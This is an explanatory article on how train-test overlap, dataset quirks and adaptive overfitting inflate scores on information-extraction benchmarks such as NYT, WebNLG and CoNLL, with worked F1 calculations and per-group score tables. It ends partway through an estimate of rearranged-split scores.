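# Benchmark overfitting and memorisation in supervised information extraction

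## Extraction tasks, benchmark scores and what a test set is for

Information extraction is the part of natural language processing that turns text or documents into structured records such as names, relations or form fields. Accounting departments use it to enter invoices, and maintainers of knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between entities) use it to add facts from news and encyclopedias. Many extraction systems are supervised, meaning they learn from texts already labelled with the right answers by people or by an automatic procedure.

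Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed part for testing. Scores on some benchmarks have risen a great deal. In *Extracting Relational Facts by an End-to-End Neural Model with Copy Mechanism*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2018) reported a score of 58.7% on NYT, a benchmark of sentences from the New York Times. The best earlier system had scored 42.0%. In *Does it Really Generalize Well on Unseen Data?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran a newer system, TPLinker, on NYT, and it scored 92.4% under a stricter marking rule. They also found that about nine in ten of the facts in the test part occur in the training part. Some of that 92.4% may therefore come from recall of training facts, but it is impossible to tell how much from the score alone.

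### Three extraction tasks

Named entity recognition means marking the spans of text that name people, places, organisations or other entities, and labelling each span with its type. Given "Marie Curie moved from Warsaw to Paris", a correct output marks "Marie Curie" as a person and "Warsaw" and "Paris" as places. Each occurrence of such a name is called a mention. The types depend on the field. For example, *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (Leaman, Islamaj and Lu, 2026) examines datasets that label entities such as diseases, chemicals and cell types.

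Relational triple extraction means finding every (subject, relation, object) triple that a sentence states. The relations come from a fixed list, but the entities are not given in advance. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the input "Chicago is located in the United States" yields (Chicago, country, United States). One sentence can contain several triples that share entities. Another of their examples, a sentence about officials in Khartoum, Sudan's capital, yields both (Sudan, capital, Khartoum) and (Sudan, contains, Khartoum).

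Field extraction takes a scanned document and returns the values of certain fields. For example, a system might read a scanned invoice and return the supplier "Hartmann Office Supplies", the invoice number 20418 and the total €312.50. Position on the page matters as well as wording, because invoices from one supplier usually share a template, in which the layout and fixed text stay the same and only the values change.

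### Parts, scores and leaderboards

The makers of a dataset divide it into training, validation and test parts, a division called the split. The model learns from the training part. Researchers use the validation part to make choices that training does not settle, such as when to stop. Zeng and colleagues stopped training at the best validation result, and Lee and colleagues, in most of their experiments, kept the version of each model with the highest validation score. Researchers use the test part only to score the finished model.

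A test set works like an opinion poll. If its items are a random sample from some source, and nobody used them to build the model, the model's average score on them is a fair estimate of its average score on further items from that source. The estimate does not extend to other sources. For example, if a collection of newspaper sentences often repeats the same facts, a random test sample from it estimates performance on similar sentences with the same repetition.

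Researchers score triples by comparing a model's output with the labelled answers. Under exact matching, which the survey *Deep Neural Approaches to Relation Triplets Extraction* (2021) describes, a triple counts as correct only if the relation and both full names are correct. If a test set contains 100 triples and a model outputs 90, of which 72 are correct, the model has made 18 wrong predictions and missed 28 of the labelled triples.

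- Precision, the share of outputs that are right, is 72/90 = 80%.
- Recall, the share of right answers found, is 72/100 = 72%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72) = 0.758, or about 76%.

The same figure can be calculated directly from the counts: 2 × 72 / (2 × 72 + 18 + 28) = 144/190. Triples are usually scored with micro F1, which pools the counts over all test sentences before computing F1, so common relations affect the score more than rare ones.

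Now suppose that 90 of those 100 triples also occur in the training part. A crude program could store every training triple and output it whenever both names in the triple appear in a test sentence. It could find those 90 triples without using any other words in the sentences. If it output no wrong triples, its precision would be 100%, its recall 90% and its F1 about 95%.

Marking rules also vary, which makes it harder to compare results over time. Zeng and colleagues had their model copy only the last word of each name, so "Nieto" counted as correct for "Enrique Peña Nieto". Lee and colleagues required the whole name. *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!* (2020) lists several papers that compared their own results under a looser rule with older results under a strict one, and so overestimated their improvement. Looser marking does not explain the rise on NYT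 from 58.7% to 92.4%, because the later figure used the stricter rule.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their score on one shared test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and letting model builders compete on the test part. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and are now the dominant way to evaluate machine learning models. One of its examples is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. MNIST still has a public leaderboard, although researchers regard the problem as solved.

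### Why the same facts land on both sides

Most splits are random, so sentences stating the same fact can end up in both training and test. Suppose 85% of a dataset's sentences go to training, roughly the share in NYT. If a fact occurs in two sentences and one is in the test set, the other has an 85% chance of being in training. For a fact with three sentences, the chance that at least one of the other two is in training is 1 − 0.15², or about 98%. Only facts that occur once are sure to be new at test time, so a dataset with few of them will produce a test set with few new facts, however often it is re-split. Lee and colleagues repeatedly split the triple benchmarks at random and never got the share of wholly new triples above 2%.

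NYT repeats facts because of how its makers labelled it. In *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010) used distant supervision, which labels sentences automatically by matching them to facts in a database. They used Freebase, a large online database, and New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. A program found names in the articles, matched them to Freebase entries by spelling, and collected sentences containing two related entities as candidate examples of the relation. The same people and places appear together repeatedly in the news, so one Freebase fact could label many sentences.

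Many of these labels give a relation that the sentence does not express. Freebase lists Roger McNamee as a founder of the investment firm Elevation Partners, but one of the matching sentences only calls McNamee a managing director there. Riedel and colleagues checked 100 matches for each of three relations and found that 31% on average did not express the relation. The figure was 38% for nationality, 35% for place of birth and 20% for "contains", which links a place to another place inside it.

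This gives memorisation a second advantage on NYT. The labelling procedure looks up a pair of names in a database, and a model that has stored the pair does much the same thing. When the sentence does not state the fact, a model that recalls the pair would gain a mark that a model going strictly by the wording would lose. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a sentence is labelled with a man's nationality but does not explicitly state it.

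Riedel and colleagues guarded against repetition in the original experiment by dividing the Freebase facts in two. They matched one half to articles from 2005 and 2006 for training, and the other half to articles from 2007 for testing. The later benchmark lacked this safeguard. Zeng and colleagues took a version of the data with 24 relations and removed sentences of more than 100 words and sentences without any triple, which left 66,195 sentences. They drew 5,000 of these at random for testing and 5,000 for validation, and trained on the rest.

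WebNLG repeats facts for a different reason. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues built it for the opposite task, writing text from data (*Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, 2017). Their program selected sets of one to seven triples from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, about entities in categories such as astronauts, buildings and sports teams. Paid online workers wrote a sentence for each single triple and, for larger sets, merged these sentences into one natural text. The astronaut category had 663 sets of triples but only 74 distinct entities, so the same facts had to recur in many combinations. For example, Alan Bean's date of birth is the only fact in one short text and appears again in a longer one with four other facts about him.

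Zeng and colleagues turned this collection into an extraction benchmark by reversing it, so that the text became the input and the triples the answer. They kept one text for each set of triples, used the original development part as the test part (703 texts), and divided the original training part into 5,019 texts for training and 500 for validation. *A Multi-granularity Interaction Network for Relational Triple Extraction* (Luo, Chen and Zhan, 2026) gives an example of the resulting overlap between training and test texts. A test sentence about bionico, a Mexican dish, contains three triples: bionico comes from Mexico, Mexico's leader is Enrique Peña Nieto, and Mexico's inhabitants are Mexicans. A training text about the same dish contains its country and the leader's name, so only the triple linking Mexico to Mexicans is new.

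### Three things called overfitting

Overfitting generally means fitting the data at hand in ways that do not carry over to other data. In work on extraction benchmarks, the word covers three separate problems.

A model can score well by memorising training items that recur in the test set. Memorising here means producing an answer because it was stored in training, whatever the input says. *Split and Rephrase* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2018) describes a model that did this on a related task, breaking a complex sentence into simple ones, with data built from WebNLG. The model scored well, but 99% of the simple sentences in the test set also appeared in training. Given only the name "Alan Shepard" repeated three times, it produced statements that Shepard was dead and had been a test pilot. Both are true, but neither was in the input. Of the 1,693 sentences the model produced on the validation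 set, 1,645 appeared word for word in the training data. On a new split in which no fact appeared in both training and test data, scores on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, fell from about 76 to between 5 and 7. A text generation model like this one can write whatever it has stored. An extraction model that copies names from the sentence has less room to do so, though it can still recall the relation between two names.

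A model can also learn regularities peculiar to one dataset, even without any repeated facts. Every sentence in Zeng and colleagues' version of NYT contains at least one triple, so a model trained on it never learns to return nothing. Most sentences in ordinary text contain no triple from the list. Saini, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *90% F1 Score in Relational Triple Extraction*, put 4,969 such sentences back into the test set alongside the existing 5,000. The F1 of OneRel, a system trained on the usual data, fell from 92.2% to 78.0%. Its recall stayed at 91.8% because the original triples were still in the test set, but its precision dropped from 92.6% to 67.8% because it extracted triples from sentences that had none. Training on sentences without triples as well raised F1 only to 80.0%. Arzt and colleagues found more generally that models with higher scores within one relation dataset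 did not do better on another, and that higher scores often indicated overfitting to the first dataset's quirks.

Adaptive overfitting means gains on one test set that arise because researchers kept choosing models by their score on it. If twenty versions of a model all have a true F1 of 90%, and their measured scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of half a point, the best measured score will be about 90.9% on average. A team that publishes that version will report a gain that does not exist. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same process on competition leaderboards, where teams change their models in response to test scores. The models then depend on the test data, and the public scores can keep improving while true performance does not.

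*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial adaptive overfitting in more than one hundred Kaggle competitions. It compared the public ranking that entrants see throughout a competition with the final ranking, which is based on a separate test set used only once. The competitions covered machine learning in general, so the result applies to extraction benchmarks only by analogy, but it does make adaptive overfitting a less likely cause of inflated scores than repeated facts.

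Each problem needs its own test. To detect adaptive overfitting, researchers need a second test set from the same source that nobody has used for choosing models. That test would miss memorisation, because a fresh random sample of NYT sentences would repeat the training facts just as the old one does. To detect memorisation, researchers have to score new facts separately from repeated ones, or change the data to remove the repetition. Dataset regularities can remain even then, because the sentences containing the new facts were selected and labelled in the same way. To expose those regularities, researchers have to use a different dataset or change the regularity itself, as Saini and colleagues did. A fall in score on a different dataset is harder to interpret, however, because the labelling rules and the difficulty of the text usually differ too.

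### When memorisation is useful

Memorisation is sometimes useful. A company that receives invoices from the same forty suppliers every month benefits from a system that has stored where each supplier prints the total. If suppliers repeat in the test set at the same rate as in the company's incoming invoices, the test score is a sound forecast of how well the system will do on those invoices, even though memorisation contributes to the score. The score becomes misleading when the company takes on new suppliers or sells the system to a firm with different ones.

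The usefulness of a stored list of names depends on the field. Leaman and colleagues observe that drug and disease names tend to be standardised in the literature on drug safety, so a list of known names should work well there. But authors in single-cell biology assemble new names from familiar parts, as in "resting CD4 memory T cells", so a list of whole names is not enough.

Memorisation fails most plainly when the task is to add facts to a knowledge graph. Lee and colleagues argue that keeping such a database up to date requires the ability to extract triples that the system was not trained on. If the training data came from the database, any fact recalled from it is already there, and extracting it again adds nothing. Recall can also do harm when the facts have changed. Enrique Peña Nieto left office as president of Mexico in 2018, but a system that has memorised the link between his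 name and the leadership of Mexico may go on extracting it from any new sentence that mentions the two together, including one about his retirement.

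## Scoring seen and unseen test items separately

The easiest way to look for memorisation is to score test items that also occur in the training data separately from those that don't. This requires no change to the dataset or the model. A model that relies on memorised answers should do much worse on the unseen items, although these can also be harder for other reasons.

### Three kinds of test triple

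Lee and colleagues divide test triples into three groups. Let S be the set of all triples in the training part. A test triple (s, r, o), with subject s, relation r and object o, is:

- entirely seen if (s, r, o) is in S;
- partially seen if it is not in S, but S contains a triple with the same subject and relation, or with the same relation and object;
- unseen in all other cases.

Suppose the training part contains only four triples: (Ana Ruiz, works for, Norvel), (Tom Beck, works for, Orlane), (Norvel, based in, Porto) and (Ana Ruiz, born in, Leeds). Four test triples would then fall into these groups:

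| Test triple | What the training part contains | Group |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana Ruiz, works for, Norvel) | The same triple | Entirely seen |
| (Mia Cole, works for, Norvel) | "Works for" with Norvel as object | Partially seen |
| (Tom Beck, born in, Porto) | Both names and the relation, but neither name with "born in" | Unseen |
| (Ivo Lang, born in, Tartu) | Only the relation | Unseen |

The "unseen" group therefore mixes two kinds of difficulty. Ivo Lang and Tartu are new names, so a model has to work out from the sentence that they are names. Tom Beck and Porto are familiar, and only the link between them is new. The test sentence about bionico contains a real example of the second kind. Its triple linking Mexico to Mexicans counts as unseen, although Mexico appears in other training triples. Luo and colleagues describe the problem in terms of "unseen" entities, but they use the same formal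 definition, which a triple can meet without containing a new entity. A low unseen score may mean that a model misses new names, fails to link known ones, or both.

A triple can also be unseen when its pair of names is familiar but the relation is different. If a test sentence stated that Ana Ruiz founded Norvel, the triple would be unseen, because no training triple uses "founded". Memorisation would hurt here, since a model that had stored the pair might output "works for" instead.

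### How much of the test sets repeats the training data

Lee and colleagues found that 89.61% of test triples in NYT and 91.10% in WebNLG are entirely seen, while 1.75% and 1.43% are unseen. Luo and colleagues later used the same definitions on the same two benchmarks and reported lower figures for entirely seen triples, 77.07% and 85.23%.

Luo and colleagues must have counted each distinct triple once, however often it occurs, which explains the gap. Their figures for NYT add up to 3,467 triples, yet the test set has 5,000 sentences with at least one triple each. Their breakdown of sentences by number of triples implies at least 7,974 occurrences in NYT, and at least 1,586 in WebNLG, where they counted 887 distinct triples.

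Lee and colleagues' percentages are consistent with counting every occurrence of a triple. Applied to the 7,974 occurrences in NYT, they give about 7,150 entirely seen, 690 partially seen and 140 unseen, which correspond to 2,672, 663 and 132 distinct triples. An entirely seen triple occurs about 2.7 times on average in the NYT test set, and an unseen one about once. In WebNLG, the averages are about 1.9 and 1.1.

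Both sets of figures are right. Luo and colleagues report the share of distinct facts that are repeated. Lee and colleagues count every occurrence, as micro F1 does, so their figures are the better guide to the benchmark score. A system that missed every unseen triple in NYT and made no other mistake would have a recall of 98.25% and an F1 of 99.1%.

### Scores for each group of triples

Lee and colleagues then scored three systems on each group. All three use BERT, a language model already trained on English text from Wikipedia and books. CasRel first finds the subjects in a sentence, then looks for an object under each relation. TPLinker links pairs of words that mark where related names start and end. PRGC first predicts which relations the sentence contains.

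When a sentence contains triples from several groups, it is unclear which group a wrong output should count against, because the output matches no labelled triple. Lee and colleagues avoided this by using only sentences whose triples all belong to one group, which excludes 147 mixed sentences in NYT and 64 in WebNLG. They call the resulting score "type F1".

| Dataset and system | Overall F1 | Entirely seen | Partially seen | Unseen |
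|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT: number of sentences | 5,000 | 4,292 | 473 | 88 |
| CasRel | 90.1% | 93.8% | 64.6% | 45.4% |
| TPLinker | 92.4% | 96.0% | 65.9% | 50.3% |
| PRGC | 89.1% | 92.9% | 65.4% | 44.5% |
| WebNLG: number of sentences | 703 | 580 | 42 | 17 |
| CasRel | 88.3% | 92.0% | 54.3% | 45.5% |
| TPLinker | 89.0% | 92.6% | 62.6% | 56.0% |
| PRGC | 88.0% | 92.1% | 56.2% | 34.5% |

On NYT, each system's F1 is 46 to 48 points lower on unseen triples than on entirely seen ones. Each system's overall F1 is only about four points below its score on entirely seen triples, so ranking systems by overall F1 largely ranks them on entirely seen triples. On WebNLG, CasRel and PRGC differ by only 0.3 points overall but by 11 points on unseen triples.

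Even the overall differences between the three systems in the table need cautious interpretation. The PRGC paper reported 92.7% on NYT, but Lee and colleagues obtained 89.1% with the official code. This 3.6-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst systems in the table.

### How far a lookup rule gets

A model may score highly on repeated triples by recalling them from training or by extracting them correctly from the sentence. To measure how well recall alone can do, Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*, built a program that stores every name and triple in the training set. When one recurs, the program gives it the label it had most often in training.

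They ran it on three smaller datasets, using the same three groups that Lee and colleagues used a year later. CoNLL04 covers five relations, such as "Kill" and "Live in", mostly between proper names. ACE05 covers broader relations, such as part-whole, and SciERC covers relations between scientific terms. The table compares the lookup rule with SpERT, one of the trained models in the study, under exact matching.

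| Dataset | Share of triples: entirely seen / partially seen / unseen | Lookup F1 | SpERT F1 | SpERT F1 by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05 | 23% / 63% / 14% | 23.0% | 64.0% | 84.8% / 59.6% / 42.3% |
| CoNLL04 | 23% / 34% / 43% | 35.5% | 69.3% | 91.4% / 67.0% / 59.0% |
| SciERC | under 1% / 30% / 69% | 0.7% | 48.2% | too few / 53.1% / 46.0% |

On the entirely seen triples of CoNLL04, the lookup rule reached an F1 of 90.9%, and four trained models scored between 90.1% and 92.6%. On the entirely seen triples of ACE05, the rule reached only 37.9%, while the trained models scored between 77.0% and 86.0%.

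Taillé and colleagues attribute the contrast to how consistently each dataset labels the same words. "President Kennedy" is always labelled as a person in CoNLL04. In ACE05, many of the labelled words are pronouns or common nouns, and "it" can refer to any type of entity but is usually unlabelled. For triples that recur, the training labels agree with the test label 91% of the time in CoNLL04 and 62% in ACE05.

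Lookup alone fails so often on ACE05 that models trained on it must use the rest of the sentence even for repeated triples. The CoNLL04 scores fit both explanations. Taillé and colleagues then removed the part of SpERT that summarises the words between two names. On CoNLL04, F1 fell from 67.0% to 60.8% on partially seen triples and from 59.0% to 54.6% on unseen ones. It rose slightly on entirely seen triples, from 91.4% to 92.3%, so SpERT did not need those words there. On ACE05, F1 fell even on repeated triples, from 84.8% to 77.0%, so SpERT needed the words for those too. When the researchers swapped the two names in some CoNLL04 sentences, three of the four models still often extracted the original triple.

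Overlap can also distort comparisons between datasets. SpERT scored about 16 points higher on ACE05 than on SciERC. If ACE05 had SciERC's mix of 30% partially seen and 70% unseen triples, SpERT's score on it would be roughly 0.3 × 59.6 + 0.7 × 42.3 = 47.5%, close to its actual 48.2% on SciERC. Averaging F1 scores is only approximate, but the result suggests that repeated triples could account for the whole difference. The same calculation for CoNLL04 gives about 61%, so overlap explains only a little over a third of CoNLL04's lead over SciERC.

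Some gains extend to unseen triples. On CoNLL04, the model TABTO scored 4.7 points higher than SpERT overall, with a lead of 1.2 points on entirely seen triples and 5.8 on unseen ones. These figures are averages over five training runs, so the differences are less likely to be due to chance in a single run.

### Seen and unseen names

In named entity recognition, a test item counts as seen if the name itself occurred in the training data. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva, 2017) compared three systems of the time on 19 test sets of news, conversations, web text and tweets. The share of unseen names ranged from 35% in one of the two CoNLL 2003 news test sets to 93% in a small Twitter collection.

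All three systems generally did worse on unseen names, though by varying amounts. On the other CoNLL 2003 test set, the widely used Stanford NER had an F1 of 95.1% on seen names and 82.7% on unseen ones. On the test set of MUC 7, an older and much smaller news collection, its F1 was also 95.1% on seen names but only 46.5% on unseen ones. Most of that fall came from missed names, as recall dropped from 92.5% to 37.2%, while precision dropped from 97.8% to 61.9%.

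Augenstein and colleagues also built a lookup program, which labels any string of words with its most frequent training label. Their figures give a correlation of about 0.58 between the lookup F1 and Stanford NER's F1 across the 19 test sets, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Their conclusion that the lookup score "consistently predicts NER performance" is therefore too strong. The share of words that belong to names predicts Stanford NER's score about as well, with a correlation of 0.57. There are also large exceptions. Lookup scored higher on ACE newswire (38%) than on the broadcast news part of the OntoNotes collection (24%), but Stanford NER scored much lower on ACE newswire (51%) than on the broadcast news (86%).

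Later systems narrowed the gap on new names by more than the usual scores suggest. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari, 2020) sorts test mentions into three groups. An exact match appears in the training data with the same spelling and type. A partial match shares at least one significant word with a training mention of the same type. All other mentions are new. The three groups make up 52%, 20% and 28% of test mentions in CoNLL 2003, and 69%, 20% and 11% in OntoNotes with its types adjusted to match CoNLL's.

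They then trained the same recogniser with different ways of turning words into numbers. GloVe gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence, while BERT and a similar model, ELMo, calculate a new list each time from the surrounding words.

| Dataset and word representation | All mentions (F1) | Exact match | Partial match | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, GloVe | 89.3% | 95.1% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
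| CoNLL 2003, BERT | 90.5% | 95.7% | 88.8% | 82.2% |
| CoNLL 2003, ELMo | 91.8% | 95.9% | 89.2% | 85.8% |
| OntoNotes, GloVe | 90.4% | 96.2% | 82.9% | 63.8% |
| OntoNotes, BERT | 93.5% | 96.9% | 88.6% | 81.1% |

On OntoNotes, replacing GloVe with BERT raised the overall score by 3.1 points and the score on new mentions by 17.3. The overall gain was smaller because repeated names made up most of the test set and their scores were already close to the ceiling. Train-test overlap can therefore hide a real improvement as well as inflate a score.

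### New words and new concepts in biomedical text

A test item can be a new name for something that appeared in the training data. For example, a model trained on texts about ibuprofen may be tested on Motrin, a brand of the same drug. Biomedical datasets often link each mention to an identifier in a medical database, so researchers can separate new names for known entities from entirely new entities.

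Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, used these identifiers to define three groups: memorised mentions, whose wording occurs in training; synonyms, which have new wording but a known identifier; and new concepts, whose wording and identifier are both new. They tested several models on two collections of article abstracts, NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR. The models included BERT and BioBERT, which is BERT trained further on biomedical articles. They report only recall for the groups, because a wrong output belongs to none of them.

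| Test set | Share of mentions: memorised / synonym / new concept | Lookup recall on memorised mentions | BERT recall by group | BioBERT recall by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 65.4% / 24.3% / 10.3% | 88.8% | 95.0% / 79.0% / 70.7% | 95.5% / 80.9% / 84.1% |
| BC5CDR diseases | 62.3% / 22.6% / 15.1% | 96.7% | 91.5% / 64.0% / 63.4% | 93.3% / 74.9% / 73.7% |
| BC5CDR chemicals | 64.3% / 8.5% / 27.2% | 96.2% | 97.0% / 72.4% / 81.1% | 97.8% / 82.1% / 87.0% |

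A dictionary of training names found more of the memorised disease mentions in BC5CDR than BioBERT did. BioBERT was more precise, and it found mentions in the other two groups, where the dictionary found none. BioBERT also outperformed BERT mainly on mentions with new wording. On BC5CDR diseases, it led BERT by 1.8 points on memorised mentions and by over 10 on each of the other two groups.

New concepts vary widely in difficulty. Kim and Kang collected 5,000 sentences that mention COVID-19, a disease absent from both datasets. BioBERT found only 45.7% of the mentions after training on NCBI-Disease, and 3.4% after training on BC5CDR diseases. When Kim and Kang changed the name to "COVID", which looks more like an ordinary disease name, these figures rose to 85.8% and 55.1%. A model can do well on a benchmark's new concepts because most of their names follow familiar patterns, such as ending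 in "syndrome", and still miss a concept whose name does not.

Kim and Kang also tried a training method that reduces the influence of words whose label hardly varies in the training data. On NCBI-Disease, it raised BioBERT's recall on new concepts from 84.1% to 86.1% but lowered overall F1 from 88.6% to 87.5%. A leaderboard that reports only overall F1 would not show the gain in recall. That gain is small, though, and precision fell, so the method is not clearly better.

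Leaman and colleagues measured overlap without running any model. For the training part A and the test part B, they calculated the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of distinct items that occur in both parts, divided by the number that occur in at least one. They calculated it separately for all words, words inside mentions, whole mentions and concept identifiers.

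Two of the nine datasets Leaman and colleagues examined show why the level at which overlap is measured matters. In CellLink, which labels cell populations, whole mentions overlap by only 9.1%, but words inside mentions overlap by 27.9% and identifiers by 40.6%. The dataset therefore mostly tests whether a model can recognise known concepts in new wording. In NCBI-Disease, identifiers overlap by only 19.6%, and Leaman and colleagues conclude that a system has to handle new concepts.

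That conclusion looks too strong given Kim and Kang's finding that only 10.3% of test mentions in NCBI-Disease are new concepts. A low Jaccard figure does not show that most test items are new. The measure counts each disease once, however often it is mentioned, and common diseases are more likely to occur in both parts. It also depends on the relative size of the parts. If the training part has 900 distinct names and the test part has 100, all of which occur in training, the overlap is only 100/900, or 11%.

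### Other reasons why new items score lower

Seen items, which occur in both the training and test parts, are usually common facts. In NYT, for example, entirely seen triples occur 2.7 times on average. Common facts tend to involve well-known people and places, which are also more likely to have appeared in BERT's original training text. Seen items might therefore be easier for a model to extract even if the labelled training sentences did not contain them.

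The groups can also differ in their mix of entity types. In CoNLL 2003, 82% of place mentions are exact matches, compared with 14% of person mentions, so comparing exact matches with new mentions partly means comparing places with people.

On NYT, wrong labels widen the gap between seen and unseen triples. When a sentence does not state the labelled relation, a model can still get an entirely seen triple right by remembering it from training, but it cannot do this for an unseen one. Wrong labels cannot explain the whole gap, because unseen triples also scored far lower on WebNLG, where people wrote the sentences to express the triples.

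Sorting the test items cannot separate recall from these other causes. To separate them, researchers need to score the same sentences twice, once with their triples in the training data and once without them.

### What 17 sentences can show

The unseen groups in the original benchmarks are also very small, with 88 sentences in NYT and 17 in WebNLG. Lee and colleagues warn that results on so few items are inconsistent. When they replaced the names in a small share of training sentences with random strings, TPLinker's F1 on the unseen WebNLG sentences rose from 56.0% to 71.4%.

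That jump may amount to three triples. If each of the 17 sentences contains one triple, a model that finds 7 of them and makes one wrong output has an F1 of 2 × 7 / (8 + 17) = 56.0%, and a model that finds 10 with one wrong output has an F1 of 2 × 10 / (11 + 17) = 71.4%. If the second model found the same 7 triples and 3 more, the evidence for a real improvement would still be weak, because three coin tosses all come up the same way one time in four.

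Each result also has a wide range of uncertainty. The 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate runs from about 22% to 64% for 7 correct out of 17, and from 36% to 78% for 10 out of 17. With 88 sentences and a rate near 50%, the interval is about 10 points either side. F1 is not a simple proportion, so these intervals are only a rough guide to the uncertainty in the published scores.

The three systems' unseen scores on NYT, between 44.5% and 50.3%, are therefore too close to rank the systems. The gap between seen and unseen scores is much larger than the uncertainty on NYT, and probably on WebNLG too. To compare systems on new facts, researchers need test sets with more unseen triples. Lee and colleagues redrew the splits to get 886 sentences with only unseen triples in NYT and 174 in WebNLG, and TPLinker's F1 on them was still below 50%.

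## Rearranging a dataset so that test triples are new

Researchers can get more unseen test triples without collecting new text by changing which sentences go into training. Lee and colleagues redrew the split so that rare triples went to the test set. Separately, they kept the original test set and deleted training sentences that shared triples with it.

### Sending the rarest triples to the test part

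The first method takes the triple that occurs least often and moves every sentence containing it to the test part, repeating this until the test part is full. Suppose a dataset has nine sentences, and the test part should hold four.

| Sentences | Triples in each sentence |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (Norvel, based in, Porto) |
| 3 | (Norvel, based in, Porto) and (Mia Cole, works for, Norvel) |
| 4, 5, 6 | (Ana Ruiz, works for, Norvel) and (Ana Ruiz, born in, Leeds) |
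| 7 | (Ivo Lang, born in, Tartu) |
| 8, 9 | (Tom Beck, works for, Orlane) |

1. The triple about Mia Cole occurs once, so sentence 3 moves to the test part.
2. The triple about Ivo Lang also occurs once, so sentence 7 moves too.
3. The triple about Tom Beck occurs twice, so sentences 8 and 9 move together, and the test part is full.

A random choice of four test sentences would separate sentences 8 and 9 in 56% of cases, and the Tom Beck triple would then be entirely seen. Under the new rule, the triples about Tom Beck and Ivo Lang are always unseen. The triple about Mia Cole is partially seen, because the training part includes Ana Ruiz working for Norvel. One fact, (Norvel, based in, Porto), still appears in both parts, because it moved to the test part with sentence 3 while sentences 1 and 2 still state it in training.

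Starting with the rarest triples keeps the test part varied. If the method had started with Norvel and Porto, three of the four test sentences would have stated the same fact.

Luo and colleagues give an example from the rearranged NYT, a sentence about a death in Regina, Saskatchewan, Canada. The sentence has five labelled triples. Training sentences state that Canada contains Regina and that Saskatchewan contains Regina, but none states that Canada contains Saskatchewan.

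Lee and colleagues kept the parts the same size as before. Later papers call the new versions NYT-R and WebNLG-R.

| Dataset | Entirely seen | Partially seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYT | 89.61% | 8.64% | 1.75% |
| NYT-R | 14.20% | 66.72% | 19.08% |
| WebNLG | 91.10% | 7.47% | 1.43% |
| WebNLG-R | 45.47% | 34.20% | 20.33% |

Most new triples in NYT-R are only partially new. NYT has 24 relations, so a new triple often shares its relation and one name with a training triple, for example when an article mentions another town in the same country. WebNLG-R keeps more repeated triples, partly because its sentences contain more triples each, and moving a sentence moves all of its triples.

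The rule as Lee and colleagues describe it does not fully explain which sentences are in these test parts. Every sentence it moves there contains at least one triple that is absent from training, so no test sentence should contain only entirely seen triples. Yet NYT-R has 348 such sentences and WebNLG-R has 155. Some sentences must have been added to the test parts in another way, which the paper does not explain.

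### Why a million random splits did not work

Random splits produce few unseen triples because most facts recur. Even the best of the million random splits that Lee and colleagues tried had only about 2% unseen triples. In *From Memorization to Discovery*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that each distinct triple occurs an average of 5.5 times in the training part of NYT and 4.6 times in that of WebNLG. If a fact appears in six sentences and one of them is in the test part, the chance that the other five all fall outside the training part is 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000.

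A few facts occur only once, but a random split is unlikely to put many more of them than average in a test part of 5,000 sentences. The original NYT test part has about 140 unseen triples. In repeated random draws, that number would vary with a standard deviation of about √140, or 12. The highest count in a million draws would be about five standard deviations above the average, at roughly 200 unseen triples or 2.5% of the total. This rough estimate is slightly above the 2% that Lee and colleagues reached, but far below the 19% they got by choosing triples deliberately.

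### Scores on the rearranged datasets

Lee and colleagues retrained CasRel, TPLinker and PRGC on the new training parts. The table shows overall F1 before and after the rearrangement, and type F1 on the rearranged test parts. The "expected" column is explained below.

| Dataset and system | Original F1 | Rearranged F1 | Expected from the new mix | Entirely seen | Partially seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
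| NYT: CasRel | 90.1% | 62.9% | 65.1% | 85.8% | 65.0% | 42.3% |
| NYT: TPLinker | 92.4% | 64.7% | 67.2% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.8% |
| NYT: PRGC | 89.1% | 62.6% | 65.3% | 81.6% | 64.2% | 45.1% |
| WebNLG: CasRel | 88.3% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 89.6% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| WebNLG: TPLinker | 89.0% | 69.1% | 74.9% | 88.5% | 52.7% | 42.9% |
| WebNLG: PRGC | 88.0% | 61.8% | 68.1% | 79.2% | 47.2% | 28.3% |

All six scores fell by 20 to 28 points. The systems missed more triples and output more wrong ones. On NYT, CasRel's recall dropped from 90.0% to 60.1% and its precision from 90.2% to 65.9%.

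A fall of this size could have two causes. The systems may have become worse at each kind of triple, or they may have done about as well as before on a test with many more of the hard kinds. The type scores make it possible to estimate how much each contributed. If CasRel's type scores on the original NYT had stayed the same while the mix changed, its overall F1 would have been about:

0.1420 × 93.8 + 0.6672 × 64.6 + 0.1908 × 45.4 = 65.1

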